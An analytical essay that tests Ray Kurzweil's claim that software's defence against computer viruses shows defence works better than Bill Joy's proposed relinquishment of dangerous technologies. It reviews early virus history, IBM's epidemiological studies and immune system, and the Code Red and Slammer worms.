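# The Computer Virus Precedent: Does Software Security Show That Defence Works Better Than Relinquishment?

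## What did Kurzweil claim about computer viruses, and what must be true for it to count as evidence?

The computer virus precedent is an argument about how to deal with dangerous technologies that can copy themselves. It comes from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on the future of technology. In *Promise and Peril*, a short essay for the magazine Interactive Week, Kurzweil (2000) pointed out that computer viruses were a new kind of self-replicator, and that people had feared they would eventually destroy the networks they infected. But the networks survived, defences developed alongside the viruses, and the damage stayed small. This gave Kurzweil some comfort about the more dangerous self-replicators he expected in the coming decades, including engineered germs and molecule-sized robots. He was replying to Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had proposed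 six months earlier that people should stop developing the most dangerous of these technologies.

Strictly, a computer virus is a program that copies itself by attaching to other programs or files, and it runs when someone opens them. A worm copies itself from machine to machine over a network, often without any user action. Malware is any software written to do harm, whether or not it copies itself. Much malware depends on a vulnerability, a flaw in other software that allows misuse. An exploit is the code or method that uses the flaw, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Antivirus programs recognise a known virus by its signature, a pattern of bytes in its code. Kurzweil used "computer virus" and "software virus" loosely, for any destructive software that replicates, so his argument covers worms as well.

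### Joy's case for relinquishment

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April issue of Wired, Joy (2000) traced his worry to a conversation with Kurzweil at a conference in autumn 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book that described humans merging with robots and coming close to immortality. After reading it, Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers.

The essay concerns three fields that Joy grouped under the letters GNR: genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Nanotechnology in this debate means building things from single atoms and molecules, and robotics includes artificial intelligence. Joy feared a disaster from each field. A terrorist, an army or a careless laboratory could release an engineered plague. Tiny self-copying machines could spread through the living world and consume it, an outcome that nanotechnologists had nicknamed grey goo.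 Intelligent robots that build more robots could displace their makers. Joy was most concerned about self-replication, which all three fields share. He wrote that a bomb goes off once, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control".

Building a nuclear weapon required, at least for a time, both rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy expected GNR technologies to require only knowledge, without large facilities or rare materials. He thought an individual or a small group could therefore start a catastrophe, which would spread through self-replication.

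Joy's remedy was relinquishment. He thought defensive shields could not be built in time and would be dangerous in themselves, so he saw no realistic alternative to holding back the technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His own precedent was the United States' decision to give up developing biological weapons, unilaterally and without conditions, because they take enormous effort to create but rogue states or terrorists could then copy them easily. He also cited the international conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993). He admitted that relinquishing GNR would be harder. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, and their commercial and military uses were hard to separate. Checking that everyone complied would take inspection on an unprecedented scale, which would threaten privacy and trade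 secrets.

### Kurzweil's answer

Kurzweil accepted most of the diagnosis. He shared the fears, he wrote, and often found himself defending Joy against critics who thought such machines impossible. He objected to the breadth of the remedy, and described the disagreement as one about the "granularity" of relinquishment. Broad relinquishment means giving up a whole field, such as nanotechnology. Fine-grained relinquishment means giving up only specified dangerous practices within a field that otherwise continues. (Joy's own wording leaves the breadth open. He wrote of technologies that are "too dangerous" and did not say exactly where the line runs.)

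Kurzweil supported fine-grained relinquishment. One of his examples was a proposal by the Foresight Institute, founded by the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler, that researchers renounce physical devices able to replicate in a natural environment. Another was the "broadcast architecture" described by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, in which a device has to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server. He argued against broad relinquishment on the grounds that miniaturisation in general is leading to nanotechnology through many separate projects, so there is no single programme to cancel. He also argued that a ban would deprive patients of the treatments the same research promises, and would drive the work underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise.

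Kurzweil made all of these points before he mentioned viruses, and none of them depends on the virus example. He then listed the protections he thought necessary besides fine-grained relinquishment: professional ethics, "oversight by regulatory bodies", defences specific to each technology, which he compared to immune responses, and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. The computer virus was his "test case", and it is relevant mostly to the technology-specific defences. He wanted to show that a technological defence against a self-replicator can work by pointing to one that already had.

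Kurzweil took "a small measure of comfort" from the history of computer viruses. A non-biological self-replicating entity had come into existence within a few decades, and people voiced strong concerns that more sophisticated viruses could destroy the networks they live in. Yet he judged the "immune system" that evolved in response "largely effective". By immune system he meant all the means of containment, which in practice are antivirus software, patches and the people who respond to outbreaks. Destructive programs still caused damage from time to time, but he put it at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit that people get from computers and the links between them. He also argued that his case is stronger because viruses are not lethal, since a deadly replicator would draw a far more intense response.

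### How the claim grew

Over the next six years Kurzweil repeated the argument to different audiences and made stronger claims for the defence. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*, a discussion printed in the journal Partisan Review, Kurzweil (2002) said that defensive systems had evolved along with the offensive ones and had "kept pace with the dangers". His forecast for lethal replicators, "We're likely to do even better", goes well beyond a small comfort.

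In April 2003, Kurzweil made the argument to Congress, at a hearing on nanotechnology that Joy's essay had helped to prompt. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he kept the phrase about a small measure of comfort but claimed that defensive technologies in software had stayed "a step ahead" of offensive ones. He also offered an explanation, which his 2000 essay had not. He argued that harmful replication stayed largely under control because responsible practitioners could freely get the knowledge they needed to fight it, and that restricting this knowledge would have slowed every response and probably tipped the balance towards the attackers.

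Kurzweil's explanation that open knowledge made the defence possible matters more than the wording about pace, because it turns the virus story into an argument against relinquishment. If he is right, a policy of limiting knowledge removes the defence along with the danger. He gave no evidence for this explanation in the testimony, and it is a claim about what would have happened under a policy that he thought nobody had tried.

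Kurzweil also said in the testimony that the software immune system accumulated as people responded to one new threat after another, without anyone designing it as a project. He expected a nanotechnological equivalent to develop in the same way, with policing nanobots, or "blue goo", to counter grey goo. He still wanted deliberate public investment in defence, but he thought it premature in 2003 to build specific defences against nanobots. He compared this to engineers preparing for software viruses before the first one existed. His use of the precedent therefore includes the idea that much of the defence can wait until the threat has taken shape.

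Kurzweil was boldest in a 2006 talk, published as *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril* (2006). He took "a measure of comfort" from the response to software pathogens, leaving out the word "small" that he used elsewhere. He said that each new pathogen meets a response "within hours, or days" and that "Nobody has taken the Internet down for even a few seconds." He granted that the system is chaotic and imperfect, and that a lot of damage gets through.

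### The figures

Kurzweil's estimate of the damage-to-benefit ratio, meaning the yearly harm from malware divided by the yearly benefit of computers and networks, changed between 2000 and 2006. In 2000 he put it at much less than 0.1 percent. In his 2003 testimony he repeated the 2000 sentence almost word for word but replaced the number with "a small fraction". In 2006 he put the damage at billions of dollars and the benefit at "hundreds of times greater". Benefits of 200 to 900 times the damage give ratios of 0.5 to about 0.11 percent, so the 2006 estimate, taken literally, is entirely above the ceiling he set in 2000.

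He did not remark on the change or cite a source for either figure. He also did not explain what he counted as damage (repair costs, lost working time, stolen money, spending on defences) or how to put a yearly value on the benefit of computing. It seems fairest to read both numbers as expressions of confidence that the benefit is enormously larger than the damage. His reasoning does not depend on whether the true ratio is a tenth of a percent or one percent.

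A larger difficulty is that even a well-measured ratio would show only that giving up computers to be rid of viruses would have been a mistake, which it clearly would have been. It would not show that the defence worked. Suppose that computing brings 1,000 units of benefit a year and malware does 1 unit of harm. The defence prevented little harm if malware would have done 2 units without antivirus software, and a great deal if it would have done 500, but the ratio is 0.1 percent in both cases. Crediting the immune system requires some idea of the harm that would have occurred without it, and Kurzweil offered none beyond the early fears that networks would collapse.

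### Regulation

Kurzweil added a point about regulation at the 2003 hearing. According to the House Committee on Science's record of it, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he told the members that viruses remained "at a nuisance level" and asked them to keep in mind that this success came in an industry with "no regulation, no certification for practitioners". He left them to interpret that observation. By 2006 he was saying that the absence of regulation was one of the reasons the defence had worked so well, because nobody certifies programmers or products and defenders can release a new countermeasure without asking permission. He acknowledged that malware writers have equal access to the same tools.

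This is in tension with Kurzweil's 2000 essay, which called for regulatory oversight. In his written testimony of 2003, he repeated that call and shortly afterwards credited an almost unregulated industry with the success against viruses. The tension therefore doesn't simply reflect a change of mind over the years.

The two positions are consistent if Kurzweil wants strict oversight of dangerous practices and light rules for people who build countermeasures. His complaint in the testimony is about rules that slow down defenders. A bioterrorist does not submit his work to the US Food and Drug Administration, while a scientist who develops an antiviral drug must. But on that reading, computer viruses illustrate only the light rules, since by his account the software industry had no oversight to test. And if freedom from regulation helped cause the industry's success, that success is a weaker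 guide to fields that governments regulate. Kurzweil saw this and conceded that "we cannot have the same confidence" about the abuse of biotechnology.

### What Joy had already granted

Joy had thought about replicating software before Kurzweil raised it. He had spent much of the previous 25 years on computer networking, and he knew that replication can run out of control when computers send and receive messages. In a computer or a network, he wrote, replication can be a nuisance, and "at worst it disables a machine or takes down a network or network service", but uncontrolled replication in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) carries "a risk of substantial damage in the physical world".

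Joy, writing in April 2000, expected replicating software to remain a nuisance, yet he still thought that GNR could end in catastrophe. This answers Kurzweil in advance, since it implies that viruses do too little harm for the comparison to hold. It also affects how much the survival of computer networks can prove. An observation favours one view over a rival only if the first view made it more likely. Kurzweil expected the nuisance too, so the outcome fits both views about equally well and, by itself, favours neither. To choose between them, we would need to know why viruses did little damage. If they could have done a great deal and defenders stopped them, Kurzweil has his precedent, but if they were never capable of much, the outcome doesn't weaken Joy's position.

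In 2000 Kurzweil agreed that computer viruses lack lethal potential, but by 2003 he was pointing out that software monitors patients in critical care, lands aircraft and guides weapons. That makes viruses more like the GNR dangers, but it also means that his claim of success has to cover hospitals and aircraft as well as office computers.

### The argument in premises

Kurzweil never set the argument out step by step. A reconstruction needs five premises, and each of them raises a question of fact.

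1. The alarm was real: informed people had good reason to fear that viruses would cripple computing. If the fear was always exaggerated, the survival of the networks is no achievement. Kurzweil named nobody who held it, so the test is the early history of viruses, up to 2000.
2. The damage stayed small. This has to be true of the internet worms of 2001 to 2008 as well as of the early viruses, and it has to survive a proper count of what malware costs against what computing is worth.
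3. Nobody restrained computing. The question here is whether laws, professional taboos or the withdrawal of risky features did part of the work.
4. Defence explains the containment. Its rivals are Joy's low ceiling, a lack of interest among virus writers in doing the worst they could, and plain luck. The record of what defenders did in each period bears on this, and so does the present contest, in which attackers and defenders both have AI tools.
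5. The new fields resemble computing closely enough, or the case for defence is even stronger in them. This needs a separate check for nanobots and other replicators that can kill, for engineered pathogens, and for AI systems that could copy themselves. The answers may well differ.

If all five premises hold, it is reasonable to expect that societies can contain the new replicators by defence, without broad relinquishment. Some premises matter more to Kurzweil than others. If software companies and researchers had quietly given up certain dangerous practices, the third premise would be false as stated. His overall position would survive, because he favoured fine-grained relinquishment anyway, but the precedent would no longer support the simpler lesson that defence works and restraint is unnecessary. The claim that defence explains the containment matters much more, because without it the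 precedent offers a good outcome but no method to apply in another field.

### How far one case can go

A single favourable case can refute a sweeping claim or show that something is possible. The computer virus is a counterexample to the claim that no society can ever live with a widely available self-replicator, and it shows that a working defence can arise without anyone planning it. However, Joy did not make that sweeping claim, and he explicitly exempted computer networks.

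One case is too few to give a dependable success rate, as a rough calculation illustrates. Suppose a person has no idea how often societies manage to contain a new self-replicator, and treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for learning from repeated trials, then puts the chance of success in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of trials so far and s is the number of successes. That chance is 1/2 before any trial and 2/3 after one success in one trial. But Joy was worried about three fields, and all three have to go well. On the same assumptions, one success raises the chance that the next three trials all succeed from 1/4 to 2/5, which is a real improvement but still less than even odds. The calculation also depends on the fifth premise, that computing and the GNR fields are trials of the same kind, and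 the improvement is smaller the less alike they are.

Another problem is that Kurzweil chose his case knowing how it had turned out. Joy did the same with biological weapons. Joy's essay also mentions contests with self-replicators that went less well. Overuse of antibiotics led to resistant and more dangerous bacteria, and using the insecticide DDT against malarial mosquitoes left them resistant to it. He cited these as examples of unintended consequences, but they are also defences that lost ground as the replicators evolved. An estimate of how such contests usually go would have to include them alongside the computer virus.

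These limits weaken Kurzweil's 2002 claim more than his 2000 one. The small measure of comfort he took in 2000 requires only that defence was responsible for much of the containment and that the new fields are somewhat like computing. In 2002 he predicted that people would probably do even better against lethal replicators. For that to follow, the likeness must hold even when replication starts to do physical harm, which is where Joy had said it breaks down.

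## How were computer viruses contained before 2000?

Fred Cohen, who built an experimental virus in 1983 as a graduate student at the University of Southern California, was one of the people who raised the early alarm about viruses. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) asked readers to imagine a disease that infects everyone it reaches, shows no symptoms, and kills all its victims on a set day. He thought a similar computer virus, if it could spread through the world's computers, would probably stop most computer use for a significant period.

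### Cohen's experiments and his theorem

Cohen wrote his virus in eight hours, for a Unix computer that many people shared. On such a machine each program runs with the permissions of whoever starts it. Cohen hid the virus in a new graphics program and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. Anyone who ran it allowed the virus to infect their own programs, and colleagues who used those programs caught it in turn. Once it reached an administrator, the attacker had every right on the system. This took less than an hour in each of five trials, less than 30 minutes on average, and less than five minutes in the fastest. Cohen used no flaws in the software. The virus needed only the ordinary sharing of programs. (As a precaution he triggered the infections by hand and did no damage.)

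The administrators then banned further security experiments on the system, including some that might have improved its defences. Cohen objected that such bans stop only the people who can be trusted to obey them. The episode illustrates Kurzweil's later claim that restrictions on knowledge hamper defenders, but one ban on one computer can't show whether defenders or attackers lose more overall.

Cohen's general analysis was more pessimistic than the experiments. A virus can spread wherever people can share information, pass on what they receive, and run it as a program. He concluded that the only provably safe policy was "isolationism", or giving up sharing, which he thought was usually unacceptable. The alternative was to let viruses in and detect them afterwards, but he had also proved that no program can detect them perfectly.

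*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) had already set out the proof, which works by contradiction. Suppose there is a perfect detector, D, which correctly determines whether any program is a virus, meaning one that infects other programs. Someone could then write a program, P, that contains a copy of D and begins by running it on P itself. If D classifies P as a virus, P exits without infecting anything, so it is not a virus. If D classifies P as not a virus, P infects another program, so it is one. D is wrong about P either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

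The theorem rules out a detector that is right about every possible program, but not one that makes mistakes, and a useful detector may make very few. Evans (2017) wrote in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Cohen pointed out that a suitable detector can catch any particular virus. His example virus marked each infected file with the digits 1234567 to avoid infecting it twice, and a scanner could look for those digits. But a virus writer who knew about the scanner could change the mark. Cohen expected viruses and defences to coexist in a shifting balance, and he could not predict which side it would favour.

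### How antivirus software recognised a virus

Commercial antivirus software dealt with viruses one at a time. Kephart, who worked on viruses at IBM in the early 1990s, described the procedure used then in *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*. When someone captured a new virus, an informal international group of collectors, many of them in the antivirus business, quickly shared samples. An expert at each company translated the virus's machine code into readable instructions, then worked out what it did and how it attached itself to other programs. The expert then extracted a signature, a sequence of perhaps 16 to 32 bytes that would appear in every copy of the virus but almost certainly not in legitimate software.

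The company added the signature to a periodic update, typically monthly, which customers installed. Their scanner then searched files, memory and the start-up areas of disks for every signature on its list. It could often also repair an infected program, because most viruses left the original program working so that users wouldn't notice the infection.

Analysing a virus could take an expert several hours or days, and many customers ran antivirus software that was more than a year out of date. Kephart thought that false alarms could do more harm than a virus, since people deleted good programs or stopped using the scanner.

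Virus writers could also try to evade signatures by making each copy of a virus different. Cohen had described a virus that inserts random, useless instructions into each new copy, so that no two copies look alike. Other viruses encrypted most of their code differently in each copy and carried a short routine to decrypt it. A scanner could still look for the decryption routine, unless that varied too.

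Antivirus companies responded with heuristic detection, which looks for general signs of a virus. One method monitors for behaviour typical of viruses. Another records a checksum of each program, a short number calculated from its contents, and raises an alarm if the number changes. A third counts small fragments of code that occur in many viruses, because one fragment proves little but a large number in the same program is suspicious.

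IBM's researchers extended the fragment method to viruses that used simple encryption. Many viruses scrambled their code by combining each byte with a key through exclusive-or (XOR), a bit-by-bit operation that cancels itself when applied twice. If a two-byte key repeats along the code, the first and third bytes, a and c, are both combined with the same key byte k. The scanner reads a XOR k and c XOR k, and XORing these two values cancels k and leaves a XOR c, whatever the key was. The scanner can therefore compare such combinations with those of known viruses without decrypting anything. In early tests this method recognised about 85 percent of the file viruses that IBM had kept out of its training, although IBM expected to lose some of that detection rate to avoid false alarms.

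### The epidemic threshold

A scanner that misses some infections can still end an epidemic. Kephart and his IBM colleague Steve White adapted the mathematics of infectious disease to computers. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) explains their basic model, in which each infected machine has some chance per day of infecting another (the virus's birth rate) and some chance per day of being found and cleaned (its death rate). If the birth rate is higher, the virus may spread until it levels off at some share of all machines, but if the death rate is higher, it may infect a few machines and then dies out.

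Some invented rates show how sharp the division is. Suppose that an infected machine infects 0.10 others per day, and that people notice and clean 8 percent of infected machines each day. The average infection then lasts 12.5 days and causes 1.25 new ones. Starting from 1,000 infected machines, with most others still clean, the number grows by 2 percent a day and reaches about 7,200 after 100 days. Now suppose that antivirus software raises the daily cleaning rate to 12 percent. This shortens the average infection by a third, to about 8.3 days, and each infection causes about 0.83 new ones. The number of infected machines then shrinks by 2 percent a day, to about 130 after 100 days and to less than one within a year.

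A virus can die out even when many machines are unprotected. Suppose half the machines have no scanner and stay infected for 12.5 days, while the other half have one and are clean after 5. If new infections fall equally on both halves, an infection lasts 8.75 days on average and causes 0.875 new ones. That is fewer than one, so the virus dies out, and people without scanners benefit from those who have them.

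However, the threshold applies to each virus separately. A scanner does not raise a new virus's death rate if it lacks the virus's signature and its heuristics miss it. The virus then spreads unhindered until an update arrives, so the defence depends on viruses spreading slowly compared with updates.

The simple model also assumes that all machines have about the same amount of contact with each other. *Threshold Conditions for Arbitrary Cascade Models on Arbitrary Networks* criticises this kind of assumption, because contact in real networks is far less even. This could matter. According to eWeek, the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani concluded that a computer virus will spread widely even at very low levels of infection. Another researcher, Alun Lloyd, replied that they had assumed a machine could catch the same virus again. Reinfection is less likely once the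 machine's scanner has the virus's signature.

### What IBM measured

From about 1990, IBM recorded every virus incident in a fixed population of several hundred thousand PCs. The PCs were in organisations that used antivirus software, trained their staff and reported infections centrally. IBM counted each arrival of a virus from outside as one incident, however many machines the virus then infected.

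Kephart and White, in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, reported that outside sources infected about 0.1 percent of the PCs they studied in the last quarter of 1991. Four years later, White and colleagues gave a similar rate for well-prepared organisations, about one incident per 1,000 PCs per quarter. By then thousands of viruses existed for DOS, then the standard PC operating system, but fewer than a tenth had ever turned up in a real incident. Ten viruses caused two-thirds of all incidents in the latest year of data.

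Kephart and White's data also give some direct evidence that defence worked. The average incident infected 3.4 PCs while the organisations were still introducing antivirus measures, and 1.6 in 1991, when the measures were in place. The share of incidents that infected more than five PCs fell from 12 percent to 2.5 percent. There was no control group, so something else might have changed. But Kephart and White also used a Dataquest survey of North American organisations to estimate that incidents there infected about four PCs and diskettes on average, and they treated the match with their own earlier figure as tentative support. They concluded that the organisations they studied were below the epidemic threshold, so a virus could get in but not sustain itself, while several viruses were above the threshold in the world at large.

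The defence seems to have contributed less outside such organisations. White and colleagues found that antivirus software was not the main reason some viruses had become rarer around the world. File viruses, which attach themselves to programs, caused about half of all incidents in the early 1990s. By mid-1995, nearly 90 percent came from boot viruses, which infect the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. Scanners recognised the common viruses of both kinds, so better scanning should have reduced both.

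File viruses declined because of Windows. Windows 3.0 and 3.1 ran on top of DOS and often failed to start if a file virus was in memory. Users then had to remove the virus to get back to work, even if they did not know it was there. With a typical boot virus, Windows started normally and the virus went on infecting diskettes. Earlier viruses had also declined by accident, as hardware changed. Brain, one of the first PC viruses, spread among machines that started from diskettes and faded as hard disks became standard. Stoned, once the most common virus in the world, could only infect diskettes in a PC's first drive, and it remained confined to 5.25-inch diskettes when manufacturers moved to 3.5-inch drives.

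This finding is more credible because it comes from a company that sold antivirus software. Scanners may still have helped worldwide by keeping every virus rarer than it would otherwise have been, even if they don't explain why one kind rose and another fell. But a fall in a particular virus is weak evidence that the defence worked, and containment was partly luck, since nobody had designed Windows to hinder file viruses.

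### Two alarms

Most viruses of this period spread only as fast as people exchanged diskettes, but the Morris worm spread over the internet. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released it in November 1988. It moved between Unix machines by using flaws in their network software and guessing passwords. It destroyed no files, but it infected the same machines repeatedly until the copies slowed them to a halt. The usual estimate, which was a guess, is that it infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the 60,000 or so then connected. Kephart wrote more cautiously of "hundreds or perhaps thousands of machines" in less than a day.

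Programmers at Berkeley, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere captured the worm, analysed it and circulated patches within about a day, while some sites cut their connections to keep it out. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to future incidents. The courts later convicted Morris.

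The Morris worm showed that the early fear for networks had some basis, because one student's program disrupted a good part of the internet overnight. The response was quick and it worked, but the patches arrived after most of the spread, and the damage stayed low partly because Morris had not written the worm to destroy anything. White and colleagues observed in 1995 that network outbreaks had so far ended within hours or days and usually had not come back, but they added that this might not always be so.

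The Michelangelo virus was much closer to the disease in Cohen's analogy. It spread quietly on diskettes and overwrote part of the hard disk of any infected PC started on 6 March. In the weeks before that date in 1992, newspapers and television networks carried predictions that hundreds of thousands, and then millions, of computers would lose their data. White and colleagues reported that people queued round the block for antivirus software and that some shops sold out. On 6 March, they wrote, the virus probably destroyed data on a few machines, but in most places it was hard to find even one verified case.

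The forecasts of millions for Michelangelo were far too high, whatever people did in response. The alarm led many people to check their machines, and virus reports in IBM's population rose to a record in the two weeks before 6 March, so the quiet day does not by itself prove that the alarm was exaggerated. But people found Stoned about three times as often as Michelangelo, and IBM's research had already shown that Michelangelo was uncommon. IBM estimated that ordinary hardware failure would ruin about as many hard disks that day as the virus would.

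Other alarms of the period had similar faults. Peter Tippett, who worked on antivirus software, predicted that each virus would multiply exponentially until it had infected about a fifth of all computers. Kephart and White showed that such forecasts could be far too high. An exponential curve fitted to their data from the first three quarters of 1990 implied a ninefold increase in incidents by the end of 1991, but the actual increase was 2.5-fold. The New York Times reported that 63 percent of some 600,000 PC users had encountered a virus, but Kephart and White pointed out that the figure was for organisations, many of which had thousands of PCs. They estimated that the mistake made the problem look about 1,000 times worse than it was.

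Kurzweil's first premise, that the alarm was real, is only partly true. Cohen and Morris had shown that rapid spread was possible, and Cohen's warning applied only to a virus that could travel the world unnoticed. But those who predicted imminent mass destruction were wrong about how common viruses were and how fast they spread.

### IBM's immune system for cyberspace

IBM's researchers expected viruses to start spreading faster. Kephart titled a section of his paper "Why current anti-virus techniques are doomed" and gave two reasons. Virus writers were producing two or three new DOS viruses a day, which already strained the experts who analysed them, and computers were becoming more closely connected. The Morris worm had spread about a hundred times faster than a monthly update cycle. In the threshold model's terms, birth rates were about to rise steeply, and death rates would have to rise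 with them.

The remedy was to automate the response. In IBM's design, heuristics on each PC watched for signs of an unknown virus. When they found any, the PC sent a sample through an administrator's machine to an IBM laboratory. A computer there ran the sample alongside decoy programs, opening and copying them so that the virus would infect them. The software then compared the decoys before and after infection to identify how the virus attached itself and which parts of its code stayed the same in every copy.

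To choose a signature, the software then broke each candidate into runs of a few bytes and counted how often those runs occurred in a large collection of legitimate programs. From these counts it estimated how likely the whole candidate was to appear in legitimate software, and kept the least likely one. After tests for false alarms, the signature and repair instructions went back to the infected PC and then to others. The developers claimed that the automated process usually took less than five minutes (Christensen, 1999, *Beyond Virtual Vaccinations*).

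Kephart also wanted a machine that found a virus to send its neighbours a "kill signal" containing the virus's signature. Infected neighbours would remove the virus and pass the signal on. Uninfected neighbours would store the signature without forwarding the signal, so it would follow the path of the virus without flooding the whole network. He recognised that false alarms, bugs or saboteurs could set off mistaken signals. In 1994 the kill signal existed only as a theoretical model.

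IBM first demonstrated the system in public in October 1997. Kephart told the Los Angeles Times' *Hot Zone* that a virus could by then spread within hours, leaving defenders only minutes to respond. White and colleagues had warned two years earlier that people would probably be too slow to respond.

The kind of threat IBM's team had foreseen arrived in March 1999 with the Melissa virus, which spread in Microsoft Word documents. When someone opened one, the virus used the e-mail program Outlook to send the document to the first 50 people in the address list. Christensen reported that Melissa went round the world within a few days, about as fast as the warnings, and that hundreds of organisations with clogged e-mail shut off their internet connections. IBM's automated system was still in pilot tests that summer, and a commercial release with the antivirus company Symantec was only planned.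 This counts against Kurzweil's later suggestion that much of a defence can wait until the threat has taken shape, because IBM's team had worked on a defence for most of the decade and it still was not ready when Melissa arrived.

### Was the defence "largely effective"?

Computer viruses were largely contained when they spread mainly by diskette. Kephart estimated in 1994 that viruses had at some time affected several hundred thousand to perhaps over a million of the world's 100 to 200 million PC users, or roughly one percent or less. Organisations that took ordinary precautions had few incidents, most of them confined to a single machine. Kephart judged virus writers and antivirus developers to be roughly evenly matched, and that was enough to keep viruses from becoming more than a nuisance.

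It is harder to tell how much the defence contributed outside those organisations. In *Are We Becoming an Endangered Species?*, Kurzweil suggested that the latest viruses would have done much more harm if someone had released them into the unprepared world of six or seven years before. This is plausible for a virus that needed only out-of-date scanners to spread, but not for Melissa, which depended on Word, Outlook and widespread e-mail and could hardly have spread in the early 1990s. New viruses and the conditions that let them spread tended to arrive together, so the comparison with an earlier world exaggerates what the defenders had achieved in between.

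Viruses had spread slowly enough to give antivirus companies time to respond, but by October 2000, when Kurzweil published his reply to Joy, that was also changing. In May of that year, the ILOVEYOU worm e-mailed itself to the contacts in its victims' address books, as Melissa had, and also overwrote files on the victims' computers. The networks survived both outbreaks, but most of the spread happened before antivirus signatures were available, and the defenders' timely responses were mainly to disconnect, filter e-mail and clean up.

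## Did the defence keep pace with the internet worms of 2001 to 2008?

Melissa and ILOVEYOU spread only when someone opened a document or an attachment. The worms that followed Kurzweil's 2000 essay spread without any user action, by connecting directly to other machines over the internet and taking them over through flaws in their software. In 2006, after the fastest of these worms had already spread, Kurzweil said that each new pathogen meets a response "within hours, or days". That is literally true of these worms. Engineers often understood a new worm within a day, and in one case many networks were blocking it within an hour, but by then that worm had infected almost every machine it could.

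### Code Red

Code Red exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. The security company eEye published the flaw on 18 June 2001, Microsoft released a patch eight days later, and the worm appeared on 12 July. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) tracked the worm by monitoring a large block of unused internet addresses. Legitimate traffic rarely goes to unused addresses, so a machine that tried several was probably infected.

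Each copy of the worm attacked addresses that it picked at random. In the first version, the random number generator started from the same values on every machine, so every copy attacked the same addresses and the worm spread slowly. Two analysts at eEye analysed the worm overnight. On 19 July a corrected version appeared and infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours, reaching a peak of about 2,000 infections a minute. It stopped spreading at midnight only because its author had programmed it to switch to attacking the White House website then.

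The patch had been available for 23 days, and many owners were slow to install it even after the outbreak. From 24 July, Moore and colleagues checked a random sample of 10,000 infected machines every day. The number with the patch grew by only about 1.5 percent a day in the first week, although the news media were warning that the worm would return on 1 August. It did return, and infected about 275,000 machines in a day. The patched share rose from 32 to 64 percent only after that. By mid-August the share was about 66 percent in Britain and 13 percent in China.

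Some owners probably didn't know they had anything to patch. The number of infected machines rose at about eight each morning, local time, and fell in the evening. Companies do not usually switch off their web servers at night, so Moore and colleagues suspected that many of the machines were office desktops whose users did not know they were running a web server. They questioned the practice of switching such software on automatically.

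Patching did slow the worm. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, estimated its growth from the traffic reaching one site. Early in the July outbreak, each infected machine found about 1.8 new victims an hour. On 1 August, the rate for the same code was only about 0.7. A worm that picks addresses at random finds victims at a rate proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so they inferred that this number had fallen to a little under 40 percent of its July level. The survey by Moore and colleagues suggests a smaller reduction.

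But patching did not get rid of Code Red, which was still coming back every month when Staniford and colleagues wrote. Nimda, a worm released in September 2001, spread in at least five ways, including by e-mail and through back doors left by a Code Red imitator. Mail servers that relied on signatures could not stop Nimda in its first minutes or hours, so it got past many companies' firewalls as e-mail and then spread inside.

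### Slammer

Slammer, also called Sapphire, appeared on 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) counted at least 75,000 infected machines and found that the worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

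Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply, and each copy tried about 11 addresses a second. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. Early in the outbreak, each infected machine sent about 4,000 copies a second on average.

The growth rate of such a worm is K = r × N / 2³², where r is the number of addresses each copy tries per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) is the number of possible addresses. For Slammer, K is 4,000 × 75,000 / 4.3 billion, so each infected machine infects about 0.07 others per second. The doubling time is ln 2 / K, or about 10 seconds. Moore and colleagues measured 8.5 seconds, and put Code Red's doubling time at about 37 minutes.

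At 8.5 seconds per doubling, one infected machine becomes about 130 after a minute and 17,800 after two. Reaching 75,000 takes 16.2 doublings, or about 2 minutes and 18 seconds. The real worm took longer because its own traffic clogged the networks. To hold it to 1 percent of the vulnerable machines, or 750, defenders would have had to stop it after 81 seconds. After another 28 seconds, it would have reached 10 percent. With Code Red's doubling time, defenders would have about seven hours by the same calculation before the worm reached 1 percent of its victims, which is at least enough time for people to notice it and respond.

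Many sites were blocking Slammer's packets within an hour. This relieved the congestion, but Moore and colleagues concluded that it did nothing to limit the spread, because almost all the vulnerable machines had been infected long before the first filters were in place. Responding in half the time would have protected hardly any more of them.

The filtering depended on luck. Slammer's packets were easy to recognise, and they used a port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) that few essential services needed. If the worm had used the port for web pages, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm did.

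The team's later article, *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), mentions cancelled flights, failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and broken data-entry terminals at the emergency call service in Bellevue, Washington. Many sites lost their connections, although most of the companies that carry long-distance internet traffic seem to have stayed stable. Kurzweil's remark that nobody had taken the internet down for even a few seconds is therefore about right for the network as a whole, but not for many individual sites.

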